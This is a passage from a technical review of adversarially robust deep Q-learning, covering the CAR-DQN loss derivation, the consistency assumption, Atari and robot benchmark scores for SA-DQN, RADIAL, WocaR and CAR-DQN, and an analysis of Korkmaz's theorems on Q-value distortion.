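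*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2024 paper's assumption, which restricts the environment, with a restriction on the adversary. It defines an intrinsic SA-MDP as an SA-MDP in which the adversary may only choose observations from B\*(s). In the three-state example, this adversary could show S2 as S3 or S3 as S2 but could not disguise S1, and the ordinary optimal policy would keep its return of 100.

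Under either restriction, the greedy policy for Q\* is provably an optimal robust policy. Its Q-values under the worst attack equal Q\*.

The proof uses a modified Bellman update, the consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator:

(T_car Q)(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · min over ŝ in B(s′) of Q(s′, a_ŝ) ]

In this formula, a_ŝ is the action with the highest Q-value at the perturbed observation ŝ. The agent picks its action based on ŝ, but the update uses that action's value in the true next state, s′.

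Repeating the ordinary Bellman update brings any two Q-functions closer together, which guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. The CAR operator lacks this property. Two Q-functions that differ only slightly may disagree about the best action at some perturbed observation, and the update can then push their values far apart. Li and colleagues therefore take Q\* as a candidate and check that it works:

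1. Under the assumption, a_ŝ is a best action in s′ for every ŝ that the adversary can show. Every term in the minimum equals the highest Q\* value in s′, so the CAR update gives the same result as the ordinary one and leaves Q\* unchanged.
2. The greedy policy's Q-values under the worst attack satisfy the same equation. For a fixed policy and adversary, that equation has only one solution, so these Q-values equal Q\*.
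3. Any other policy, facing its own worst adversary, takes actions whose Q\* values are at most the highest in each true state. Its return falls short of the optimum by the discounted sum of these shortfalls, none of which is negative.

The conclusion also follows from a shorter argument. An agent that sees false observations can't get a higher return than the best one possible without an attack. Under the assumption, the attack never changes what the optimal policy does, so the policy still gets that best return.

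The theorem is relevant to the dispute about Q-values because it shows that, when the assumption holds, an agent could be robust and also have perfectly accurate values for every action. It doesn't show that robust agents must have accurate values or that training with a robustness penalty leads to Q\*. Korkmaz has opposing theorems about the effect of such a penalty.

### Why a small average error is not enough

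Standard training aims at Q\*, so if the optimal policy is robust, it is puzzling that a standard agent collapses under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that minimizes the average error, which can be small even when the error is large in narrow regions.

Suppose the state is a position on a line from 0 to 1, and at every point moving right has a value of 10 and moving left has a value of 9. A network has learned these values exactly, except in 100 spots, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where it assigns moving right a value of 8. The spots cover a thousandth of the line, so the average error for moving right is 0.002, and the agent chooses correctly in 99.9% of positions. But every position is within 0.01 of a spot, so an adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by up to 0.01 can make it move left anywhere.

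Bounding the largest error rules this out. The true action gap is 1, so if every Q-value is within 0.5 of the truth, moving right still has the higher value at every point.

Li and colleagues prove the general claim with a walker on a line from −1 to 1. Moving right earns an amount proportional to the walker's position, and moving left earns the negative of that amount. The best policy is therefore to move right from positive positions and left from negative ones. Their proof covers all the error measures known as Lᵖ norms with finite p, including the ordinary average. However small the permitted error, they construct a Q-function that stays within it and gives the wrong action in only a small fraction of states, yet is vulnerable in every state. If the largest error is instead at most δ, the vulnerable states lie in an interval around 0 whose length is about 2ε plus a multiple of δ.

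A training algorithm can't measure how far Q is from Q\*, because Q\* is unknown, but it can estimate the Bellman error, which is the gap between Q(s, a) and the average of its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The Bellman infinity-error, e, is the largest such gap over all states and actions. If D is the largest distance between Q and Q\*, then each Q-value is within e of its average target, and each average target is within γD of Q\*. So D ≤ e + γD, which gives D ≤ e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the Q-values can be off by up to 100e. To guarantee that they are off by less than 0.5, training would have to bring e below 0.005.

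A small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Li and colleagues give an MDP in which the average error can be tiny while the largest distance from Q\* is many times greater. The 2025 paper makes a similar argument for PPO, that the policy must be close to a good one in the worst state and not just on average.

These results show what could happen, but they don't show that training produces networks with narrow spots of large error. Li and colleagues leave how training leads to vulnerable networks for future work.

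### From the largest error to the CAR-DQN loss

CAR-DQN, the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network, is the training method that Li and colleagues derive from this theory. (Korkmaz calls it ORP, for "optimal robust policy".) Their starting point is a weighted version of the Bellman infinity-error:

L₁ = the largest value, over all s and a, of d(s, a) · |TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a)|

TQ(s, a) is the average target, and d(s, a) measures how often the agent visits s and takes action a there. The weight reflects the fact that an agent learns from the states it visits. The next version brings in the ε-ball:

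L₂ = the largest value, over all s and a, of d(s, a) · max over ŝ in the ball of |TQ(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a)|

In general, L₂ is larger than L₁, although Li and colleagues present them as equal. Suppose a frame has a weight of 0.1 and an error of 0.2, while a perturbed copy that never occurs in the game has a weight of 0 and an error of 5. These two images contribute at most 0.02 to L₁. In L₂, the perturbed copy's error gets the original frame's weight, so the contribution is 0.5.

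Perturbed frames usually don't occur in ordinary play. Li and colleagues prove that if the agent visits only isolated states, L₁ can be zero while the Q-values elsewhere are wrong by any amount. Including the ball therefore changes the objective substantively, and it is the step that makes training cover perturbed inputs.

L₂ still requires a target for ŝ, which the program can't compute. The game continues from the true state s, so no one observes the reward and next state that would follow from ŝ. The program uses the target for s instead:

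L₃ = the largest value, over all s and a, of d(s, a) · max over ŝ in the ball of |TQ(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a)|

The network thus learns to value ŝ as a disguised version of s, which is what a defender wants. Li and colleagues prove that L₂ and L₃ differ by at most a constant times ε if rewards and next-state probabilities change gradually from one state to another. This condition fails when transitions are deterministic and neighbouring states lead to different next states, because a next state then has probability 1 from one state and 0 from its neighbour, however close the two are.

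Finally, the program can't search every state for the largest error. It takes a small random sample of remembered steps and gives more weight to those with larger errors:

loss = the sum over the sample of αᵢ · fᵢ

fᵢ = max over ŝ in the ball around sᵢ of |yᵢ − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|

αᵢ = exp(fᵢ/λ) / the sum over the sample of exp(fⱼ/λ)

Here yᵢ is the usual target, computed from the single reward and next state stored in memory. In the earlier example of an agent firing a shot, the target was 5.95 and the Q-value was 5.0, so the error was 0.95. If the Q-value of firing ranges from 4.7 to 5.2 within the ball, f is 5.95 − 4.7 = 1.25.

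The setting λ controls how much the largest errors dominate the loss. For three steps with errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, λ = 1 gives weights of about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61 and a loss of 1.06. As λ approaches 0, the loss approaches the largest error, 1.5. When λ is infinite, the loss is the plain average, 0.73. The program approximates the maximum within each ball with either PGD or interval bounds, and replaces the absolute error with the Huber loss.

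Li and colleagues varied λ, and the results suggest that the maximum within each ball matters more than the maximum over states. In RoadRunner, under a PGD attack of one grey level, the agent scored 48,230 with λ = 1, 36,760 with the plain average and 24,540 with only the largest error in each sample. A standard agent scored 0. Using only the largest error is closest to the theory but scored worst of the three, perhaps because it discards all but one step in each sample. In the other three games, the agent scored nearly as well under attack as without it in all three settings.

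Throughout the ball, CAR-DQN's loss pulls the value of the action taken towards a target that contains a real reward. It has no separate robustness penalty and, unlike SA-DQN's loss, doesn't treat the action the agent currently values most highly as correct. But it never compares one action with another, so the agent's choice is stable only if the errors stay small relative to the action gap.

### How rare are the excluded states?

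Taken literally, the consistency assumption permits only trivial tasks when the state space is connected, meaning all in one piece. Any two states can then be joined by a chain of states, each within ε of the next. Under the assumption, neighbours in the chain have the same best action, so one action is best everywhere. Any nontrivial task on a connected space has decision boundaries, where the best action changes, and the states within ε of a boundary violate the assumption.

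This argument may not apply to Atari because the frames that occur in a game don't vary continuously. When a bright ball moves by a pixel, some pixel values typically change by far more than two grey levels. If two frames require different actions and differ by more than two levels in at least one pixel, no image is within one level of both frames at every pixel. An agent could then choose the right action for all images within one level of either frame and switch actions somewhere in between, among images that the game never shows.

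The formal theory doesn't fit this picture well, because it treats every perturbed observation as a state with its own Q\*. An image that can't occur in the game has no future rewards, so its Q\* has no obvious meaning. One could assign it the Q\* of the frame it was perturbed from, but then the assumption would hold by definition wherever the balls don't overlap.

Li and colleagues argue that violations are rare. They prove that, if Q\* is continuous almost everywhere, every state that violates the assumption is within ε of a state where two or more actions tie for best, or where Q\* jumps in a way that changes the best action. They estimate the volume of these violating states at around εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be practically zero for images with thousands of pixels.

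The proof of this rate, however, covers only a continuous Q\* with a finite number of ties. In two or more dimensions, a finite number of points can't divide a connected region such as a box, so the best action would have to be the same everywhere except at the ties. A boundary between regions with different best actions is a curve or a surface, and the volume within ε of it normally shrinks in proportion to ε, which is far slower than εᵈ.

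That volume can be large even when ε is tiny. Suppose images have 84 × 84 pixels, each with an independent and uniformly random brightness between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether the average brightness is above one half. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.0034. By changing every pixel by one grey level, an adversary can shift the average by 0.0039, enough to cross the boundary in about 75% of images. This example shows that many states can be near a thin boundary. It isn't an estimate for Atari, where frames aren't random and the best move seldom depends on overall brightness.

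Even rare violations can greatly reduce the return. Suppose the walker on the line receives rewards equal to its position, and both ε and the length of a step are 0.01. From 0.005, the optimal policy moves right and, with γ = 0.99, earns a return of about 63. An adversary can show the walker −0.005 instead, so it moves left to −0.005. The adversary then shows it 0.005, so it moves back to the right. This repeats forever, and the walker loses 0.005 at each step, for a return of −0.5. Only about 1% of the line is within ε of the boundary, but a walker that starts there can lose its entire return. A policy of always moving right would earn 63 from the same start under any attack, so the optimal policy is not the best robust policy in this case.

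Li and colleagues don't report how often a perturbation of one grey level changes the best action in Atari games. They show 15 frames, five each from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, in which an attack changes a DQN's action but, they argue, not the best action. This is a judgement, because Q\* is unknown in these games. The illustrations also mark which way the ball, cars or trucks are moving, which the agent couldn't see because these experiments used single frames instead of stacks of four. Two moments in Pong can therefore look the same to the agent but have different best actions, and the theory doesn't account for this.

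Their other evidence is that CAR-DQN's scores during training were similar with and without a ten-step PGD attack, in four games with five training runs each. Similar scores would be expected if damaging boundary states were rare, but an agent can be just as stable while playing worse than it could. In the same study, an SA-DQN agent for Freeway scored 30.0 both with and without the attack, while a standard agent scored 33.9 without it.

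Pong provides more direct evidence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an SA-DQN agent with a certification rate of 100% scored a perfect 21, so robustness and optimal play were compatible in those episodes, whether or not the consistency assumption holds. The results from the other three games can't show this, because no one knows what score an optimal player would get.

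## How well do certified agents play Atari games, with and without attack?

When an attack changes pixels by up to one grey level, the perturbation size used in training, certified agents keep nearly all of their score in the four Atari games that researchers usually test, while standard agents lose almost all of theirs. Without an attack, agents trained with the newer methods score as well or nearly as well as standard agents. The results are less reassuring when the perturbations are larger, when the attacker plans ahead, or when the picture changes in ways that the training did not cover.

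### The usual test

The four games are Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In BankHeist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze of banks, and in RoadRunner, the player is a bird that flees a coyote and dodges trucks. Oikarinen and colleagues used these games to compare their agents with earlier ones, but they suspect that earlier researchers chose the games for being easy for Q-learning, so the results may not carry over to harder games.

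The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the attacker, who knows the network's weights, may alter every frame the agent sees. Li and colleagues used two attacks, ten-step PGD and MinBest, which comes from Huang and colleagues. Both are designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely, without taking into account what will happen later in the game. Running PGD for longer doesn't seem to make the attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues' most robust RoadRunner agent scored an average of 44,732 against ten steps of PGD and 44,678 against 50.

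The table below comes from the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, which tested all five agents under the same conditions. Each score is an average over 50 episodes. They used the original SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, retrained WocaR because its official code prepares the games differently, and trained CAR-DQN themselves. All four robust agents trained with perturbations of one grey level, using bounds on the ε-ball rather than a PGD search. For each perturbation size, the table shows the lower score from the two attacks.

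| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels | 5 grey levels | Actions certified at 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 89.8% |
| | WocaR | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 97.9% |
| | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
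| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 99.8% |
| | WocaR | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 99.2% |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,317 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 | 99.1% |
| | RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,329 | 733 | 98.2% |
| | WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,302 | 1,041 | 98.7% |
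| | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 81.9% |
| | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 95.6% |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76.0% |

The difference between standard and robust agents is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the robust agents is less certain. In RoadRunner, most average scores have a standard error of around 1,000 points. CAR-DQN's lead over RADIAL there is about two standard errors without an attack and about one under an attack of one grey level.

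These errors reflect chance variation within the game but not in training, which can matter more. A second agent trained the same way may play quite differently. In their experiments with simulated robots, Li and colleagues therefore trained 17 agents for each setting and reported the median one. The Atari table instead describes individual agents, including two that their developers had chosen to release. Li and colleagues also trained each Atari method five times, but show those runs only as learning curves.

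The agents also had different amounts of training. The standard agent trained for 6 million steps, and RADIAL and CAR-DQN started from that agent and trained for another 4.5 million. Li and colleagues say all the robust agents were trained this way, but Zhang and colleagues report a total of 6 million frames for SA-DQN. Longer training may therefore explain some of the robust agents' advantage over the standard agent without attack.

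### The cost in undisturbed play

Robust training lowers scores the most in Freeway, where SA-DQN scores 12% less than the standard agent and WocaR 9% less. RADIAL and CAR-DQN each score only about 2% less. In BankHeist, SA-DQN scores 6% less, while the other three match or slightly exceed the standard agent. Every agent has a perfect score in Pong, which is too easy to show whether robust training lowers performance.

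In RoadRunner, all four robust agents outscore the standard one, by 5% to 19%. Li and colleagues see such results as support for their theory that the best policy can also be robust. But the gains are uncertain. Li and colleagues' figures give the RADIAL agent a gain of 11% over the standard agent. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested their RADIAL agent and the same standard agent over 20 episodes, RADIAL scored 44,495 and the standard agent 43,390, a gain of less than 3% and well within the sampling error.

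Earlier defences lowered agents' scores much more. RS-DQN, the two-network method of Fischer and colleagues, scored 239 in BankHeist and 12,107 in RoadRunner without an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with half of their frames under attack. These agents scored 25.4 in Freeway and 22,944 in RoadRunner without an attack, and almost nothing under attack.

The newer methods avoid a large loss in score only with suitable settings. RADIAL's margin between two actions is a fraction c of the difference between their Q-values. Oikarinen and colleagues set c to 0.5 for simplicity and did not tune it, but other values gave drastically different results. In RoadRunner, the score without an attack was 20,385 with c = 0.25, 44,495 with c = 0.5 and 4,870 with c = 0.75. Li and colleagues repeated the test and found a similar pattern, with scores of 14,678, 46,224 and 3,992. Both groups think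 the strictest setting forces the agent into a simple policy that scores poorly. In BankHeist, that setting gave a score of 896 both without an attack and under PGD at one, three and five grey levels.

SA-DQN depends in a similar way on how tightly the program bounds the network's outputs over the ε-ball. Oikarinen and colleagues retrained it with plain interval bounds instead of Zhang and colleagues' tighter ones. It still scored 21 in Pong, but in BankHeist it scored 0 even without an attack. Tighter bounds don't always help, though. They raised RADIAL's score without an attack from 33.2 to 34.0 in Freeway but lowered it from 44,495 to 35,240 in RoadRunner.

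Training can also damage an agent that was already playing well. In Li and colleagues' learning curves, SA-DQN's and WocaR's scores without attack fall noticeably during training in BankHeist, and so does RADIAL's in RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to penalties that conflict with the TD loss and so teach the agents worse actions. They also suggest other causes, such as batch size and loose bounds, and the curves don't distinguish between these explanations. They acknowledge that CAR-DQN is occasionally unstable too.

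### Perturbations larger than those in training

Under attacks of three grey levels, the certified agents play Pong, Freeway and BankHeist almost as well as they do without attack. They lose more in RoadRunner, where RADIAL keeps 91% of its unattacked score, CAR-DQN 58%, and SA-DQN and WocaR about 45% each. At five levels, RADIAL keeps half of its RoadRunner score and SA-DQN only 7%.

No method is the most robust in every game. RADIAL does best in RoadRunner under the larger attacks, but it is the weakest of the four methods in BankHeist at five levels. In Pong at five levels, SA-DQN loses almost every point, while CAR-DQN wins every point.

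Neither attack is consistently stronger. RADIAL's Pong agent still scores a perfect 21.0 under PGD at five levels but only 4.9 under MinBest. In RoadRunner, PGD is more damaging to SA-DQN, which scores 3,074 under PGD and 12,324 under MinBest. Using only one attack would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of these agents.

Attacks can even raise the score. WocaR scores 43,686 in RoadRunner without an attack and 45,636 with one. Some of the increase may be chance, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the attack is designed only to change the agent's action, so if that action was not the best one, the replacement may be better.

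Training with a larger ε gives more protection against large perturbations but lowers the undisturbed score. Li and colleagues retrained RADIAL and CAR-DQN with a larger ε for RoadRunner. Each score under attack in this table is again the lower of the two.

| ε in training | RADIAL, no attack | RADIAL, attack at 5 levels | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, attack at 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 46,224 | 23,248 | 49,398 | 15,592 |
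| 3 grey levels | 34,656 | 27,926 | 47,348 | 24,862 |
| 5 grey levels | 35,160 | 34,592 | 42,545 | 38,150 |

When the training ε rises from one level to five, CAR-DQN's unattacked score falls by 14% and RADIAL's by 24%, but both agents become much better at withstanding five-level attacks. Training at the strength of the expected attack does not always give the best score under that attack, however. Against three-level attacks, the RADIAL agent trained at one level scores 42,036, while the one trained at three levels scores 34,374. The attack barely lowers the second agent's score, but that score was already lower without the attack.

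Agents trained with a PGD search are more fragile than those trained with bounds. In RoadRunner, the PGD-trained CAR-DQN scores 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under an attack of one grey level, which is nearly as good as the version trained with bounds. At five levels, its score falls to 2,574. The PGD-trained SA-DQN scores 33,380 without an attack, 20,482 at one level and 0 at three.

### What the certification rate adds

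Published scores for the same method agree fairly well between papers, but certification rates don't. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report average scores of 44,732, 44,300 and 44,960 under ten-step PGD at the same attack strength. They report certification rates of 47.5%, 60.2% and 81.9%. Li and colleagues also report two rates for CAR-DQN in this game, 76.0% in their main comparison and 94.7% in a separate experiment. A certification rate depends on the network, the tightness of the bounds and the frames the agent encounters, so small differences in it mean little.

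The certification rate is also a weak guide to the score under a stronger attack. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN has the lowest certification rate of the four robust agents at one grey level but the highest score. At three levels, the bounds certify none of RADIAL's actions in any game, yet RADIAL loses at most 9% of its score. Only SA-DQN and WocaR have any certified actions at three levels. SA-DQN's rates are 91.2% in Freeway and 40.9% in BankHeist, and WocaR's are 15.0% and 9.3%. At five levels, none of the four agents has any certified actions.

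A certification rate of 100% is still useful because it guarantees SA-DQN's scores of 21.0 in Pong and 30.0 in Freeway against attacks of one grey level, for the episodes tested. RADIAL's score of 45,990 in RoadRunner has no such guarantee, even though 99.4% of its actions are certified.

### Estimating the worst possible score

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the worst possible score with the Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which is the score the agent gets if it takes the lowest-valued action that an attack might cause in each frame. They count an action as possible if the upper end of its Q-value interval is at least as high as the highest lower end among all the actions. Suppose the intervals for three actions are 4.6 to 5.3, 4.2 to 4.8 and 1.0 to 2.5. The highest lower end is 4.6, so an attack might cause the first or second action but not the third.

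Oikarinen and colleagues compared this estimate with an exhaustive search. The search takes so long that they limited the task to scoring the first point in Freeway within 80 frames. For three of the five perturbation sizes, the two methods agreed on every episode. For the other two, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy method was too optimistic about the remaining three. This is encouraging, but full episodes are much longer, so a greedy choice has more chances to go wrong.

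With perturbations of one grey level, the estimates are close to the scores under PGD, except for SA-DQN in RoadRunner:

| Game | SA-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, GWC | RADIAL, PGD | RADIAL, GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,197 | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 | 0 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

SA-DQN's true worst-case score could be anywhere from 0 to 44,300. The estimate of 0 may be too low because the bounds may include actions that no real perturbation can cause, and about 40% of the agent's actions in that test had no certificate. For RADIAL, the estimate is close to the score under attack, which makes it more likely that its high score reflects real robustness.

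An agent trained with the policy-learning algorithm A3C, without robustness training, shows how wide this range can be. It won every point in Pong under PGD attacks of up to three grey levels, but its GWC at one grey level was −21, the worst possible score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the agent withstands PGD partly because its network has layers that filter out many small changes in the input, and partly because its training involved more randomness.

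### Attackers that learn

PGD and MinBest attack each frame separately, so they might perturb a frame in which any action would do, or push the agent towards an action that is just as good. A stronger attacker would aim to lower the total score. The theory of SA-MDPs shows that attacking a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the attacker can be another trained agent.

Li and colleagues used two such attackers. In SA-RL, the attacking agent learns which perturbation to apply to each observation. In PA-AD, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, a learned agent chooses the direction in which to push the victim, and FGSM then finds a perturbation that pushes it that way.

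Li and colleagues used these attackers on simulated robots, not on their Atari agents. The robots observe a list of numbers about their bodies instead of an image, and Li and colleagues trained them with PPO or a robust version of it. The results below are for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. MAD is a gradient attack designed to change the robot's action as much as possible at each step.

| Agent | No attack | MAD (gradient attack) | SA-RL (learned) | PA-AD (learned) |
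|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 4,622 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 3,356 | 997 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 2,316 | 426 | 1,353 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,373 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| CAR-PPO | 4,755 | 4,637 | 4,307 | 4,303 |

Under the gradient attack, the standard agent loses only 2% of its score and appears almost as robust as SA-PPO. Under PA-AD, the standard agent loses 93% and SA-PPO loses 80%. The same happens with other robots, though less severely. PA-AD lowers SA-PPO's score from 3,518 to 1,286 in Hopper and from 5,367 to 2,355 in Ant, while MAD lowers it by less than 15% in each.

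CAR-PPO holds up far better in Walker2d, but the result depends on λ, which controls how much the largest errors dominate the loss. The agent in the table used λ = 100, one of three values Li and colleagues tried. With λ = 10 and λ = 1,000, the lowest scores under any attack were 1,098 and 1,362, respectively, close to the results for SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO. The advantage may therefore be hard to reproduce on a new task, where the right value isn't known in advance.

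These results give reason to doubt the Atari scores under PGD and MinBest, though more for some agents than others. A learned attacker could not lower SA-DQN's scores in the Pong and Freeway tests at one grey level, because every action had a certificate. It would have more opportunity to lower CAR-DQN's scores in RoadRunner, where about a quarter of the actions had no certificate. At three or five grey levels, it would have an opportunity to lower almost every agent's scores.

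### Changes outside the ε-ball

All these Atari attacks change each pixel by at most a few grey levels, but many ordinary changes to a picture are much larger. Raising the contrast by 10% can take a bright pixel from level 200 to 220. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can replace a dark pixel with a bright one, a change of perhaps 200 levels. A person would barely notice either change, but the robustness penalty and the certificates don't cover them.

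Korkmaz investigated this kind of robustness in 2023 and found, according to Li and colleagues, that even SA-DQN and RADIAL agents remain vulnerable to changes along "policy-independent sensitivity directions". This means someone can choose a harmful change without knowing anything about the agent's network. Such changes could therefore also occur by accident, for example through a badly adjusted camera.

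Li and colleagues mention this result in their review of earlier work, but they didn't test CAR-DQN on such changes. Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that RADIAL addresses only perturbations of bounded size, not changes in the environment's conditions.

They suggested extending RADIAL to changes in contrast and brightness. In principle this is straightforward, because brightening a picture adds the same amount to every pixel. A program would have to bound the Q-values over a range of one number, the amount added, instead of thousands, one for each pixel, even if the change were large. But each type of change would need its own bounds, and an agent trained against changes in brightness would have no guarantee against blurring or rotation.

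Oikarinen and colleagues tested one kind of change outside the ε-ball, new game levels. They trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each of three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically, then tested the agents on levels drawn from each game's full range. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | Agent | Training levels, no attack | New levels, no attack | New levels, PGD at 5 grey levels |
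|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | Standard PPO | 30.2 | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 28.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| Coinrun | Standard PPO | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | Standard PPO | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

RADIAL lowers the score on familiar levels in all three games, but in Fruitbot and Coinrun it does not lower the score on new levels. It also protects against attack on new levels, although in Jumper neither agent plays well enough there for the protection to matter much. The result depends on having enough variety in training, since RADIAL did worse than standard PPO when trained on only ten levels of Fruitbot. The new levels change what is in the picture but not how it is rendered, so these tests don't address the concern about contrast, blur or shifts.

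### What a score cannot reveal

An agent's score depends only on the actions it takes, and actions that are stable under attack can still score poorly. The clearest example is an early version of RADIAL that Oikarinen and colleagues tested in Freeway. It scored 21.75 without an attack, under PGD at one, three and five grey levels, and on the greedy worst-case measure. All of its actions had certificates, but it scored about a third less than the standard agent.

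A good score doesn't show that the Q-values are right either. All five agents in the main comparison score a perfect 21 in undisturbed Pong, but they could do so with Q-values that are too high or that rank the inferior actions wrongly, as in the earlier paddle example.

Attacks add little information about whether a well-protected agent's Q-values are accurate for the actions it ranks lower. An attack makes the agent take those actions only if it succeeds, and attacks of one grey level rarely succeed against certified agents. To check those Q-values, researchers have to make the agent take the lower-ranked actions or compare its Q-values directly with the returns that follow.

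## Why might the robustness penalty distort Q-values?

The penalty that Korkmaz (2026) analyses can distort Q-values because it continues to fall after the agent's choice of action is safe (Theorem 3.7). Her other main result, Theorem 3.3, gives a different reason, which is that exact values may leave the agent vulnerable to perturbation if the Q-function is simple enough. Both theorems are correct, apart from one easily repaired step in a proof, but they support narrower conclusions than she draws. Her proofs are algebraic. The numerical examples below and the alternatives to her solutions are new calculations that do not come from her paper.

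### When exact values are fragile

Theorem 3.3 concerns linear Q-functions, in which each action's value is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. Korkmaz takes two states, s₁ and s₂, at a distance of 1 from each other, with these true values:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | ε/10 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Action 1 is best in s₁ by a small margin, and action 2 is best in s₂. On the straight line from s₁ to s₂, a linear Q-function changes each action's value at a constant rate. Action 2's value rises faster and overtakes action 1's at a distance of ε/(2 + ε) from s₁, which is less than ε. With ε = 0.05, action 1 leads by 0.005 in s₁ and loses its lead at a distance of about 0.024, well inside the ε-ball. Every linear Q-function that matches Q\* in both states therefore fails to be ε-invariant.

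Korkmaz then gives a linear Q-function that is ε-invariant and still ranks the actions correctly. It raises the values in s₁ to 0.8 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2. The value of action 1 is too high by a factor of 8/ε, or 160 when ε is 0.05.

This factor is much larger than robustness requires. Korkmaz's alternative moves the crossing point a third of the way to s₂, although an ε of 0.05 requires only a twentieth. If action 1 leads by g in s₁ and the values in s₂ stay as they are, the crossing point is at g/(g + 0.2), which is more than 0.05 when g is more than about 0.0105. The action gap in s₁ therefore has to roughly double from 0.005, whereas Korkmaz increases it to 0.1.

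The wider gap doesn't require overestimation either. Lowering the value of action 2 in s₁ from 0 to −0.006 is enough and leaves the other three values exact. If all four values may change, none of them has to be wrong by more than about 0.0027. Korkmaz claims only that an invariant Q-function with overestimated values exists, not that her alternative is the closest one to Q\*. The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable in this problem, but not that the values must be too high or the error large.

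The order of her choices also matters. She fixes ε first and then constructs a problem in which the best action's lead is a tenth of ε, but in a given problem the lead is fixed and ε can vary. If the lead is 0.005, the exact linear Q-function is invariant for every ε below 0.024.

Finally, the result depends on the Q-function being linear. A network with a single ReLU can avoid the conflict. Let x be the distance from s₁ along the line, and let action 1's lead be 0.005 − 0.228 × ReLU(x − 0.1). The lead stays at 0.005 up to a distance of 0.1 and then falls to −0.2 at s₂, so the values are exact in both states and no perturbation of 0.05 changes the choice in either. A deep Q-network contains thousands of ReLUs, but it also has to fit a vast number of frames at once. The theorem may still describe what happens where the network lacks the capacity to bend everywhere it needs to. Nobody has measured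 how often that happens.

All of this requires invariance only at s₁ and s₂, but Korkmaz's definition requires it in every state. If the points between s₁ and s₂ were states too, no Q-function whose highest-valued action differs between s₁ and s₂, including Korkmaz's own alternative, could satisfy the definition.

### A problem in which wrong values lower the loss

In Theorem 3.7, Korkmaz constructs a problem in which a Q-function with inflated and wrongly ordered values has a lower training loss than Q\*. She analyses the SA-DQN penalty without the floor that limits how low it can go.

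The problem has two states and three actions. Every action leads from s₁ to s₂ or from s₂ to s₁, so the choice affects only the immediate reward. Action 1 is best in s₁, action 2 is best in s₂, and action 3 is second-best in both. Korkmaz writes the rewards in terms of the discount factor γ and two constants, δ and η, which turn out to be the true values of the second-best and worst actions. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.30 and η = 0.25, the numbers are:

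| | Reward in s₁ | True value in s₁ | Reward in s₂ | True value in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.25 |
| Action 2 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Action 3 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 |

An agent that always chooses the best action earns 0.1 at every step, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. An agent that takes action 3 in s₁ and the best action at every later step gets a return of −0.60 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.30.

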